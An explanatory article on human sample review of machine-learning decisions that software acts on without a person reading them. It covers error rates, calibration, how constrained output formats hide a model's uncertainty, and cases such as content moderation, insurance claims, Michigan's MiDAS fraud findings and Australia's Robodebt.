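# Human Sample Review of Automated Decisions That Only Software Reads

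## What are decisions that only code reads, and what is a sample review?

An unread decision is an output of a machine-learning model that software acts on without a person reading it first. For example, a model examines a customer's complaint and returns the word "refuse", and a program finds that word in a data record and sends the rejection email. Companies handle insurance claims, remove posts and maintain product catalogues this way, mostly because they get more cases than an affordable staff could read. In a sample review, people select a share of the unread decisions, work out the right answer for each, and use the results to measure and correct errors.

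Software made decisions on its own long before today's models. A shop's program, for example, could refuse any return made after 30 days. A programmer can read that rule and predict its result for any order. Nobody can read a trained model and list the cases it will get wrong, so people have to find its mistakes by looking at the decisions it has made.

### One refund request, from start to finish

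An imaginary retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a day, and a language model decides all of them. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text. It takes in text, and often pictures, and produces text. One customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked base and attaches a photograph.

Software first gathers the input: the message, the photograph, the price and delivery date from the order database, and the retailer's refund policy. It sends all this to the model with an instruction to answer in a fixed format. What comes back is a short data record. One field holds the decision, and the format allows only two labels there, "approve" and "refuse". Another holds a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely the answer is to be right. For the kettle it is 0.94. (Whether answers with that score really turn out right 94% of the time is a matter of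 calibration, the match between scores and results.)

A rule in ordinary code then acts on the label. If the label is "approve", the program refunds the customer through the payment service; if it is "refuse", the customer gets a standard letter. Finally, the program logs the request, the label, the score, the model version, the time and the action. A reviewer who checks the decision a week later depends on that log entry. If the retailer kept the label but deleted the photograph, nobody can tell whether the kettle was cracked.

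A human clerk might have added "cracked, I think, but the picture is blurred", but the rule can use only one word. Even when the model gives its reasons, they can look sound and still lead to the wrong label. Lovejoy (2025), in *Mission-Critical Evals at Scale*, gives a medical example from Anterior, whose software handles prior authorisation, the consent that an American health insurer gives before a patient receives a treatment. A guideline asked whether the patient had had a brain scan "suspicious for" multiple sclerosis. The model cited real findings from a scan and answered yes. But the patient had already been diagnosed, and Lovejoy explains that, under the guideline, a scan is "suspicious" only while the disease is unconfirmed. The reference answer, which the checkers accept as correct, was therefore "False". Code that receives only the model's "True" cannot detect the mistake.

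Code can detect some errors on its own. Benson (2025), in *Quality Assurance and Feedback Loops*, recommends validation rules, which are automatic tests that send a record to a person when something in it looks wrong, such as letters in a currency field, a negative paycheck, or an employee aged over two hundred. The retailer could use the same kind of test to flag a refund larger than the price of the order. But the test would miss a refund that was wrongly refused, because "refuse" is a valid label even when the customer deserved the money.

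### Counting the errors

The retailer's model can go wrong in two directions. A false approval pays a refund that the policy did not allow, and the retailer bears the cost. A false refusal turns away a customer who had a right to the refund. (On a social network the equivalents are a forbidden post that stays up and a permitted post that comes down.) The error rate is the number of wrong decisions divided by the number of all decisions, and for this retailer it differs a good deal between cases with high and low confidence scores:

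| Confidence score | Decisions a day | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
| Low | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

These are the true figures for the retailer's day, but the retailer doesn't know them. Its log has 10,000 labels and 10,000 scores, but no record of which labels are wrong. Somebody has to look at cases to find out, and one reviewer can check about 100 a day.

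An error rate also depends on its denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts mistaken removals at less than 0.1% of the content that users produced in a quarter. The denominator includes every post, and most were never candidates for removal. Suppose users post a million items and the platform removes 2,000 of them, including 500 by mistake. It has wrongly removed 0.05% of all content, but 25% of its removals are mistakes. Both figures are correct, and the second matters more to someone whose post was removed.

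Drift is a change over time in the incoming cases or in the model that alters the error rate. For example, the retailer may start selling phones, whose faults are harder to see in a photograph, fraudsters may learn which wording gets a refund, or the model's supplier may ship an update. For this reason, Benson warns against dropping human review just because a model did well in its first tests. The change can also be abrupt. Meta reports that a bug more than doubled its number of false positives (here, wrong removals) for a very brief period in late 2025.

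### Four places for a person

The retailer could have somebody approve every decision before the software acts on it, but at 100 cases per reviewer per day, it would need 100 reviewers. Benson argues that companies dismiss this option too quickly, since checking a decision often takes far less effort than making it, and automation can save money even when people check all of its output. That holds where volumes are modest or a mistake is very expensive, but 100 salaries are hard to justify for checking kettle refunds.

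Under escalation, which is cheaper, the software passes some cases to a person before it acts and handles the rest alone. The retailer would usually pick a threshold, a confidence score below which a case goes to a reviewer. If the threshold falls between the two groups in the table, 1,000 requests a day go to ten reviewers and the software decides the other 9,000. Its coverage, the share of cases it decides without a person, is then 90%. A company can also escalate cases where a mistake would be too costly, such as refunds above a certain sum, regardless of their score.

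Sample review usually comes after the action. One reviewer takes a random 100 of the day's 10,000 decisions and checks each against the message, the photograph and the policy. If 200 of the 10,000 are wrong, the sample will contain two of them on average. Correcting those two leaves 198 errors, so sample review is close to useless for repairing decisions, but it is useful for estimating the error rate. Because every decision had the same known chance of being selected, finding 2% wrong in the sample is evidence that roughly 2% of all 10,000 are wrong, including the 9,900 that nobody checked. How far to trust a single day's estimate depends on the size of the sample.

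People can review a decision after the software has acted on it and still be in time to correct it. Benson distinguishes a later audit from a review within what he calls a window of easy correction. He compares the review to a restaurant owner checking the evening's bills against the card receipts before the charges settle. Such a review doesn't slow the software, and people can still reverse a bad decision quietly. A retailer that sends its refunds to the bank in one batch at midnight, for example, has all day to correct them.

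The last place is appeal, where the customer who got the refusal letter asks for another look. Escalation and appeal both correct individual cases, often the ones that matter most to somebody, but neither gives the error rate across all decisions. The ten reviewers who handle escalated refunds find 11% of the model's answers wrong, which is more than five times its overall error rate. Appeals mislead in a different way, because customers choose whether to appeal, and hardly anyone appeals against a refund they should not have received.

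### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

Social networks probably produce the largest streams of unread decisions on public record. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which the European Union's Digital Services Act requires, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary user content in the EU between January and June 2025, 19.3 million of them (81%) by automated means. The automated share was over 99% for spam but about 11% for violence and incitement, where a threat and a joke may use the same words. Social Media Today (2026), citing TikTok's own filing, reports about 104 million removals in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. The filing lists 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

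Meta's account includes all four places for a person. People handle every formal notice of illegal content, including about 654,000 from users in those six months, except duplicates, which get the decision already made on the original. Software picks out some other posts for human review according to their severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. Meta also audits random samples of decisions by both its human reviewers and its algorithms. Users can complain too, and they did so 2.25 million times about removals of ordinary content. Facebook restored 786,000 items after complaints, but some of these cases began in earlier periods, so dividing one number by the other doesn't give an accurate success rate. Before a new tool launches, the software only logs what it would have done and people check those entries, which amounts to a sample review before any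 harm is done.

However, the accuracy figure that Meta gives in that report is an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automated actions that the company later reversed, rather than a result of the random audits. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. Meta calls it only approximate, since some errors are never reversed and some reversals do not correct an error. For ordinary content on Facebook alone, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The rate alone is not enough to tell whether the software is worse at Maltese or Maltese speakers are more likely to complain.

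Grocery catalogues use much the same machinery as the moderation of posts. Lin's *Scaling Catalog Attribute Extraction with Multi-modal LLMs* describes a system that the American delivery company Instacart was using in 2025 to fill in product attributes such as flavour, size or "organic". The model takes a product's text and pictures and outputs a value of a fixed type, such as a number. From "3 boxes of 124 tissues", for example, it should work out 372 sheets. The value then passes into the catalogue's data pipeline, and shoppers see it as a search filter or a "Gluten-Free" badge. Human auditors review and correct values with low confidence scores. The system also periodically samples the results for new products, and either people or another language model evaluate the sample to detect a fall in quality. Lin counts the company's first attempt at the "organic" attribute as a success, although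 5% of its values were wrong.

Insurance claims decisions are more like the retailer's. The insurer Lemonade states in its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report that listed American companies file with their regulator, that it automated roughly 55% of its claims from start to finish as of the end of that year. Its claims program takes the customer's first report in 96% of cases. The program sends claims that it has no authority to settle, or that raise concerns, to human specialists, whom it chooses by expertise and workload. Lemonade therefore automates a much smaller share of its decisions than the imaginary retailer does, and it routinely escalates claims to people. It also warns investors that its algorithms could overpay claims, which would be false approvals. Companies list such risks as a legal precaution, so the warning is not evidence of how often overpayment happens.

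Anterior, the prior-authorisation company, has limited what its software can do without human review. As Lovejoy describes the pipeline, the software either approves a request or escalates it to a clinician; it cannot refuse one. A mistaken escalation takes up a clinician's time and may delay the patient, but only a mistaken approval can take effect without anyone seeing it. Staffing the reviews still quickly becomes a problem as volume grows. Lovejoy assumes, as in the refund example, that one person can review 100 cases a day, so checking half of 1,000 daily decisions takes five clinicians. At 10,000 decisions a day, checking half takes fifty, more people than Anterior employed in total at the time. Checking only 5% brings the team back to five, but leaves 9,500 decisions a day that no clinician has seen and whose quality the company has to infer.

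## What happens to a model's uncertainty when no person reads its answer?

A customer wants a refund for a lamp she bought in one of the imaginary retailer's shops. The retailer accepts returns for 30 days. It is 5 April, and the only proof of the purchase date is a photograph of a creased receipt, on which the day in March could be a 3 or an 8. She is three days late if it is a 3 and has two days left if it is an 8.

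If a shop assistant describes the case to the model in a chat window, the model might answer "probably outside the return window, but the receipt is unclear". The assistant can then ask to see the paper receipt, look up the card payment, or accept the lamp to avoid an argument. When software reads the same model's answer, the output is only "refuse", and the customer gets the standard letter.

### Where the doubt disappears

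A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it picks one. Suppose, at the start of the answer about the lamp, "probably" has a probability of 50%, "refuse" has 6%, "approve" has 4%, and other sentence openings share the rest.

The retailer's format allows only "approve" and "refuse". *ClaimDB* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims against databases, describes constrained decoding, the usual way to enforce such a format. Before picking a token, the software blocks all tokens that would break the format. This removes "probably" and every other way to open a hedged sentence. The two labels had 10% of the probability between them, and after rescaling "refuse" has 60% and "approve" 40%. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) warns that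 constrained decoding can force a choice among extremely unlikely tokens. The output is always a valid label, even when the model has no good grounds for any of them.

The software then picks the more likely label, so a 60% "refuse" and a 99% "refuse" both become "refuse". It discards the probabilities unless a programmer has set it to store them.

Adding a free-text field doesn't solve the problem. The model may write "date on receipt hard to read" in it, but the rule that sends the letter only checks whether the label is "refuse". The remark stays in the log, where perhaps nobody will ever read it. The customer reads that her return came too late and has no reason to suspect that a sharper photograph could change the result.

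### What readers do with a hedge

How much this loss matters depends on what a reader would have done with the hedge. Wording does affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), readers relied 4% of the time on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time on answers that began "I am certain it's".

It is harder to show that hedges also help people decide correctly. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional search engine that got four of the questions wrong. For one of these groups, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". The experimenters hedged right and wrong answers alike, so a hedge was no clue to whether an answer was correct. Even so, agreement with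 the system fell from 80.9% without hedges to 74.8% with them, and the share of correct final answers rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges such as "It's unclear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

An uninformative hedge could help because participants were free to look elsewhere, and they reported searching the internet more often when an answer was hedged. In an exploratory breakdown, a first-person hedge on a wrong answer raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, while a hedge on a right answer lowered it only from 92.2% to 89.2%. But people who saw no AI answers got 74.2% right, so the hedges helped mostly by undoing some of the harm from wrong answers. A program that receives "I'm not sure" can't search elsewhere unless someone has programmed it to.

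Readers are also bad at sensing doubt that the text doesn't express. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The experiments measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78, but people who read the ordinary explanations reached only about 0.6. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models were older ones, such as GPT-3.5, but the result is relevant to decisions that no person reads, because code can read the internal probability directly,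 and in these experiments that was a better guide than the prose.

Readers benefit most when the hedges fall on the wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 210 people judge recorded moves from a puzzle game, in which an AI picks the piece that a human partner describes. The five groups of judges saw different versions of the same moves:

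| What the judges saw | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 57% | 79% |
| The same, plus hedges that the experimenters put on about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| The same, plus hedges wherever the model's own doubt was high | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and the board itself | 30% | 65% |

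A real system could produce only the hedges based on the model's own doubt, because the experimenters' hedges required knowing which moves were wrong. Compared with the plain description, the hedges based on the model's doubt stopped about 7 more of every 100 wrong moves, but also more than 18 more of every 100 right ones.

Showing people numbers or colours instead of phrases has mixed effects too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested displays of a model's uncertainty on 192 people answering medical questions. Highlighting doubtful words made participants agree with the model more, and scores for each step of its reasoning made them check outside sources less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

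Even without a fixed format, some of a model's doubt would never reach a reader. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models favour helpful, decisive answers and hedge little. A chat window might therefore not have protected the customer with the lamp, because the assistant would have had a chance to notice the problem only if the model mentioned it.

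### Deciding in advance what doubt should do

A reader weighs doubt at the moment of decision, together with the price of the lamp and the trouble of asking for another photograph. Code can respond to doubt only through a rule that somebody wrote earlier. The retailer's staff therefore have to decide beforehand that, for example, an unreadable date leads to a request for a better picture and a conflict between two documents goes to a person. (Where to set the threshold for passing cases to people is a separate calculation.)

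People who write a rule have to consider all the cases it will decide. A shop assistant who is 60% sure that a customer returned a lamp too late might refuse the refund and forget about it. But if the 60% is accurate, a rule that refuses every such request will turn away about 40 customers in every 100 who are entitled to a refund. Few managers would approve that policy, even though it only repeats the assistant's decision.

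Afterwards, too, people can see the model's doubt only in groups of cases. The lamp refusal on its own was either right or wrong. Across the retailer's decisions, the doubt shows up as a higher error rate, with 11 errors per 100 low-confidence decisions compared with one per 100 high-confidence decisions. To make that comparison, the retailer needs a confidence score for every decision and the right answers for some of them.

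### Three ways to obtain a confidence score

**Token probabilities** come from the calculation that picks the label. For the lamp, the software would store the 60%. This number measures how strongly the model favours one word over the permitted alternatives, which isn't necessarily the chance that the refusal is correct. The rescaling also hides that the two labels together had only 10%. In the puzzle game, GPT-4.1's raw probabilities averaged 0.97, though it chose the right piece only 53% of the time. Poelitz and colleagues corrected the average with temperature scaling, which flattens all the probabilities by one factor fitted to answers that people have already checked, but the corrected scores were no better at separating right choices from wrong ones. Suppliers don't always provide token probabilities, and the researchers could not get them for GPT-5 or GPT-5.5.

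For open answers, Steyvers and colleagues varied the method by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it was true or false, and taking the probability of "true" as the score.

**A stated number** is easier to get, because the model only has to be asked for it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 in a separate call after the answer. The reply is itself generated text, and as the title indicates, it may reflect how firmly the model is committed to its answer more than whether the answer is right. The number can still be useful. When Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to spread its belief over all the puzzle pieces, it gave the chosen piece 55% on average, close to the true rate of 53%.

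In other tasks, the confidence a model reports hardly varies. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) had open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, review scientific papers. The models rated the papers 3 to 5 points higher than human reviewers did on a ten-point scale, and reported a confidence of 8 to 9 out of 10 throughout. A confidence threshold can't separate bad reviews from good ones if their confidence scores are nearly the same.

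**Agreement between repeated answers** measures how stable an answer is. The retailer could submit the lamp case ten times, with some randomness in how the software picks tokens, and record 0.7 if seven answers are "refuse". This would probably reveal that the model switches between a 3 and an 8, but it would miss a mistake that the model makes every time, such as applying a 14-day limit from an old version of the policy. It also takes ten model calls per request instead of one, or 100,000 calls a day for 10,000 requests.

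### Checking the scores against results

Suppose the retailer checks its model's calibration, the match between scores and results, on 1,000 old requests with damaged receipts, for which its staff have since established the right answers:

| Confidence score | Requests | Average score | Actually right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 600 | 95% | 510 (85%) | 10 points |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 80% | 210 (70%) | 10 points |
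| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 60% | 60 (60%) | 0 points |

The model is overconfident in the upper two groups and well calibrated in the lowest. Over all 1,000 requests, its average score is 87% and its accuracy is 78%, a gap of 9 points. Researchers often report the expected calibration error, which is the average size of the groups' gaps, weighted by each group's share of the cases. Here it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 points, usually written as 0.09. The two figures match because no group is underconfident. If one group were 10 points too high and another of equal size 10 points too low, the overall gap would be zero but the calibration error would still be 0.10.

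A well-calibrated score isn't necessarily useful. If the retailer's model gave all 10,000 of its daily decisions a score of 0.98, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 2% are wrong, but the score wouldn't help identify those 200 errors. A model whose scores are all far too high can still put most of its errors near the bottom when its decisions are ranked by score.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of recent models in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. In one test, they gave eight models 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images with up to ten options each. The questions were hard for all eight models, with accuracy ranging from 27.2% to 63.5%, and every model was overconfident on average. The best-calibrated, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, had an average stated confidence 10.1 points above its accuracy and a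 calibration error of 0.108. The largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 59.6 points.

The researchers also tested the models on 8,000 text questions from another benchmark, MMLU-Pro. They asked each model to answer in JSON, a common text format for data records, with an option letter, a short justification and a whole-number confidence score from 1 to 100. Several models were again strongly overconfident, though answers with higher scores were usually more accurate. Choi and colleagues conclude that the scores can be used to sort answers into groups but can't be treated as literal probabilities.

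Multiple-choice exams are a poor guide to how overconfident a model will be in refund decisions. A model that is right 98% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 2 percentage points on average, because confidence can't exceed 100%. Any greater overconfidence would have to be in particular kinds of cases, such as damaged receipts, and a company will find it only by checking those cases separately.

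### Does the fixed format cause errors of its own?

The format can hide the model's doubt, and it may also change the answer. For large commercial models, the effect looks small. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) compared asking for a format in the prompt with enforcing it through the supplier's software. In three models from Google and OpenAI, enforcement changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points, though this comparison used only 115 audio-based cases. In the main test of 21 models, every model produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

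Small models can lose more accuracy. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcing the format lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points on Llama-3.1-8B, two models of about the same size. Requesting JSON without enforcing it changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across the three models tested. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) also reports substantial losses from enforcement in several settings where small models solved mathematics problems. The effect varies too much between models for a general rule, so a company should test its own model on the same cases with and without enforcement before relying on the format.

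The format also affects the confidence score. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, models that chose from a short verbal scale were better calibrated than models that gave a percentage. But their scores separated right from wrong answers less well, probably because the scale had few steps. Replacing full labels with single tokens, such as letters, reduced accuracy, but constrained JSON with letters separated right from wrong answers best on average. The most accurate format may therefore not be the best one for identifying wrong answers.

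### An output record that keeps doubt usable

The retailer can recover much of the lost information by changing what it asks for. For the lamp, the model and the surrounding software could fill in this record:

| Field | Entry for the lamp | What the retailer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "unsure" | Hold back the automatic letter |
| Likelier answer | "refuse" | Check later how often such leanings are right |
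| Confidence score | 0.60, from token probabilities | Group cases and compare scores with results |
| Missing evidence | "purchase date unreadable" | Ask the customer for a clearer photograph |
| Version | Model, prompt and format | Trace a rise in errors to a change |

The entry for missing evidence should come from a fixed list, because code can be written in advance to handle "purchase date unreadable" but not an arbitrary sentence. The list also needs the entry "nothing missing", because a model that has to fill in a field may invent an answer. *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026) cites a finding by Iwanowski and Gahbler that models required to report object positions in a fixed structure could make up objects to fit it.

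The version field has to cover more than the model's name. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which tests small models under format rules, treats the behaviour it measures as the joint result of the model, the prompt, the decoding method, the format and the validation code. If the retailer rewrites its prompt, last month's calibration table may no longer apply, even though the model is the same. The paper's log also stores the raw output, so a reviewer can see whether a mistake came from the model or from the code that parsed its answer.

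Models may use an "unsure" label at the wrong times. In the puzzle game, they seemed to ask for clarification too rarely. GPT-4.1 asked on only 3.5% of turns and GPT-5 on 16.7%. Vague instructions made the models hold back more often. But when Poelitz and colleagues added pieces that looked like the right one, the models made many more errors and showed barely any more doubt. When the models worked from images, their first choice changed on 38% of turns, mostly to one of the lookalikes, and they were almost as confident in the new choice as in the old one. Similarly, the retailer's model might answer "unsure" when a receipt is missing but confidently accept a receipt for a similar lamp.

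Marking too many decisions "unsure" is just as much of a problem. Poelitz and colleagues calculated that if the models hedged whenever their doubt exceeded its median level, they would flag 57% to 68% of their wrong moves, but also 41% to 48% of their right ones. If the retailer's model matched the better end of both ranges, it would mark 136 of the day's 200 errors "unsure", along with 4,018 correct decisions, and the retailer would need about 42 reviewers to read them all. The low-confidence group in the running example contains 110 of the errors and needs ten reviewers.

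Refund requests may well be easier to judge than puzzle pieces, so these figures illustrate the risk but don't predict the retailer's results. The retailer can measure its own results by having people check some "unsure" cases and some firm decisions. The model is using the "unsure" label too often if reviewers can quickly settle nearly all of those cases from the same photographs the model saw, and too rarely if they find firm refusals based on unreadable receipts.

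## Why review a random sample when complaints and confidence scores already exist?

The retailer learns of some errors without drawing a sample. Customers write in when a refusal seems unfair, a later event occasionally proves a decision wrong, and low confidence scores mark requests where mistakes are common. These sources are good for finding individual errors, and they cost less than paying someone to check a random sample. But they are poor measures of how often the model is wrong, because the cases each one covers differ from the rest.

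### Who complains

Suppose 120 of the day's 200 errors are false refusals and 80 are false approvals. The 80 customers who received money they weren't owed have no reason to complain. Some of the 120 who were wrongly refused believe the refusal letter. Others decide that a cheap kettle isn't worth an hour of their time, or can't find the complaint form. If 30 of them complain, the retailer learns of only 30 of the 200 errors, and those complaints are mixed in with others from customers who were correctly refused.

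The number of complaints can also change when the model hasn't. If the retailer moves its complaint form to a page that fewer people find, complaints fall even though the error rate stays at 2%. Social networks have a similar problem with user reports. Pinterest found that these correlate only weakly with how much harmful content people see.

### Refusals that nobody can check against events

Companies often judge a decision by its outcome. If a bank lends to 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them fail to repay, it knows that 5% of its loans went bad. But its records don't show how many of the 300 applicants it rejected would have defaulted. Most of them might have, or they might have repaid as reliably as the borrowers did, in which case the bank turned away about 285 good customers.

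Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *The Selective Labels Problem* uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases him. The defendants with known outcomes are therefore those judges already considered safe to release, not a random sample of all defendants.

Giving more weight to borrowers who resemble the refused applicants can help only if the bank has such borrowers. If it refuses everyone without a fixed address, it has none. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. Statisticians are still working on the problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*,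 discusses new methods for evaluating a system with data from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

Sample review avoids the problem when the right answer depends on evidence that already exists. The retailer's decision doesn't change whether the kettle was cracked, so a reviewer with the photograph can check a refusal as easily as an approval. A reviewer who reads a refused loan application can see whether the software misread the applicant's salary, but can't tell whether she would have repaid. To learn that, the bank would have to lend to a random few of the people it normally refuses and wait to see whether they repay. That costs money, and a court could hardly do the same with defendants.

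### Errors with high confidence scores

The ten reviewers who handle the retailer's low-confidence requests can correct up to 110 errors a day. They see none of the 90 errors among the other 9,000 decisions because those requests never reach them.

The retailer might accept 90 errors in 9,000 if it could be sure the rate would stay that low. Suppose it starts selling phones, and the model misjudges photographs of damaged screens with high confidence. High-confidence errors triple to 270 a day, and the overall error rate rises from 2% to 3.8%. If nothing changes among the low-confidence requests, the ten reviewers still find about 110 errors in 1,000 and report nothing unusual. sysdesign-wiki's *Human-in-the-loop quality sampling*, an engineering reference page, gives this as the main reason to review a random sample as well as doubtful cases: when inputs change, for example because a new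 format of nutrition label appears, a model can be wrong while its scores stay high.

After the change, a random sample of 100 of the day's decisions would contain about four errors instead of two. One day's sample couldn't establish that the error rate had risen, but several weeks of samples could. Before the change, a daily sample of 100 contains on average just under one of the 90 confident errors, while reviewing low-confidence cases finds none of them.

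### Why the mistakes come in batches

A model that misreads the tax field on one supplier's invoice will probably misread it on every invoice from that supplier, whereas a tired clerk typing invoices will occasionally swap two digits on more or less any of them. Prove AI, which sells tools for auditing AI systems, lists other causes of clustered errors, such as a prompt that mishandles all multi-page documents or a model update that introduces errors from a particular date.

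Suppose 40 of the retailer's 90 confident errors come from one shop whose new till prints the end date of a promotion above the purchase date. The model reads the wrong date and refuses the refund. A clerk reading these receipts would probably become suspicious by the third one. The software handles each request separately, so it sends 40 wrong refusals a day, or 1,200 in a month. Each customer knows only about their own refusal. If a few complain, different employees may give them refunds as a goodwill gesture without anyone comparing the receipts.

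Another objection sometimes made to random sampling is that errors cluster. Prove AI describes a company that checks 200 of its 40,000 invoices in a quarter and finds three bad ones, all with the same supplier's layout. The average error rate is 1.5%, but the rate may be close to 100% for that supplier and close to zero for everybody else. If each invoice is picked separately at random from the whole quarter, the sample gives a fair estimate of the average even when errors cluster, so Prove AI goes too far in saying that sampling arithmetic assumes scattered errors. (Taking 200 consecutive invoices from one morning would not guarantee a fair estimate.) But the average may be the wrong thing to know, and a small sample can easily miss a small cluster.

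The receipts from the faulty till make up 0.4% of requests, so a daily sample of 100 will usually contain none of them. Over a month it should contain about a dozen. If the reviewers record the cause of each error as well as the right label, they are likely to notice the same cause appearing a dozen times. The retailer can then search its log for every refund request from that shop, which finds the remaining errors much faster than a larger random sample would.

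### Michigan's fraud findings

Two government systems show how long errors of this kind can last. Both mainly applied fixed rules and neither was a language model, so they are evidence about decisions that software carries out without a person reading them, not about how often today's models make mistakes.

The first is MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015 it issued many fraud findings without any person's involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a later review of every fraud finding from that period against which the accused person had not appealed:

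| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Reversed findings, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

A higher figure, 93%, comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and covers only some of the cases.

Appeals had settled 4,955 cases from the same period, so the review reversed almost nine times as many findings as the appeals process had handled in total. Many of the accused probably never had a fair chance to appeal. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports that a state audit found the agency had not given people proper notice of the accusations in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time.

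The appeals that went ahead were a strong warning. Open Minds reports that they confirmed fraud in only 8% of cases. But people with a good case are more likely to appeal, so these results did not rule out that the uncontested findings were sound. A random sample of all the findings would have avoided this bias. Since 85% of the computer's findings were wrong, even ten cases drawn at random would almost certainly have shown that most were wrong.

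The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, the person had received too much money but had not intended to cheat, so the accusation of fraud was wrong.

The reviewers would also have needed the right standard. By May 2017 the agency had overturned 6,872 findings in which staff had some part. Its progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributes 72% of those reversals to the agency's practice of taking the wages an employer reported for a quarter and spreading them evenly over the weeks. Someone who worked in January and February, lost the job and claimed benefits in March would then appear to have earned wages while claiming to be out of work. Until the US Department of Labor disallowed the practice, a reviewer who followed the agency's method would have marked these findings as correct, and reviewing even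 a random sample would have turned up few errors. To find the mistake, somebody had to ask the employer what the person earned each week.

Employers often didn't supply those figures even during the later review, and the agency then reversed the finding. Some reversals therefore mean only that the agency lacked evidence of fraud, not that the claimant had told the truth.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services made a very similar mistake with Robodebt, the scheme it used to recover overpaid welfare benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly among the fortnights and compared that average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked for an explanation, and if the person couldn't disprove the difference,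 it demanded money back.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, examined the scheme in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). The report includes the case of Ms H, who left a job in November 2010, moved house and then claimed benefits. The tax data showed her with the same employer for the whole year, so the software assigned her wages for months when she had none. The department billed her A$5,874.53 and eventually reduced the debt to zero. Mr S, who worked irregular shifts as a security guard, confirmed his income online because the yearly total was right, without realising that the department would average it. He was billed A$3,777.43, which was also reduced to zero.

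The mistake repeatedly affected the same kinds of people. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the later public inquiry, points to people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. Averaging also made some people's debts too low, as Glenn notes, and those people had no reason to object.

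Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 of the highest-risk discrepancies a year. The department expected about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17. It saved labour partly by no longer using its legal powers to get wage records from employers, so people had to find their own payslips, which were sometimes six years old.

Glenn reviewed the scheme and found that about 20% of people whom the department contacted turned out to owe nothing, a similar share to that under the old manual process. He was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. But he also asked whether the department had estimated how many debts were too high or too low. It had not, and he suggested that it test "a sizeable sample" of debts, including those of people who had never answered the first letter.

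In *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System*, Manthorpe (2019) reports that the proportion of debts the department later reduced fell from 16% to 8%, and that monthly complaints to the Ombudsman about data matching fell from 459 in January 2017 to 80 in December 2018. He took the first figure as a sign that the department had lowered the risk of demanding too much. But the department reduced a debt after the person contacted it with better information, so the proportion also falls when fewer people do that. He also describes a test on 2,155 cases in which a new tool correctly predicted 93% of the discrepancies that led to no debt. The department compared the tool's predictions with the outcomes of its own procedure, so the test would not have revealed an error common to both.

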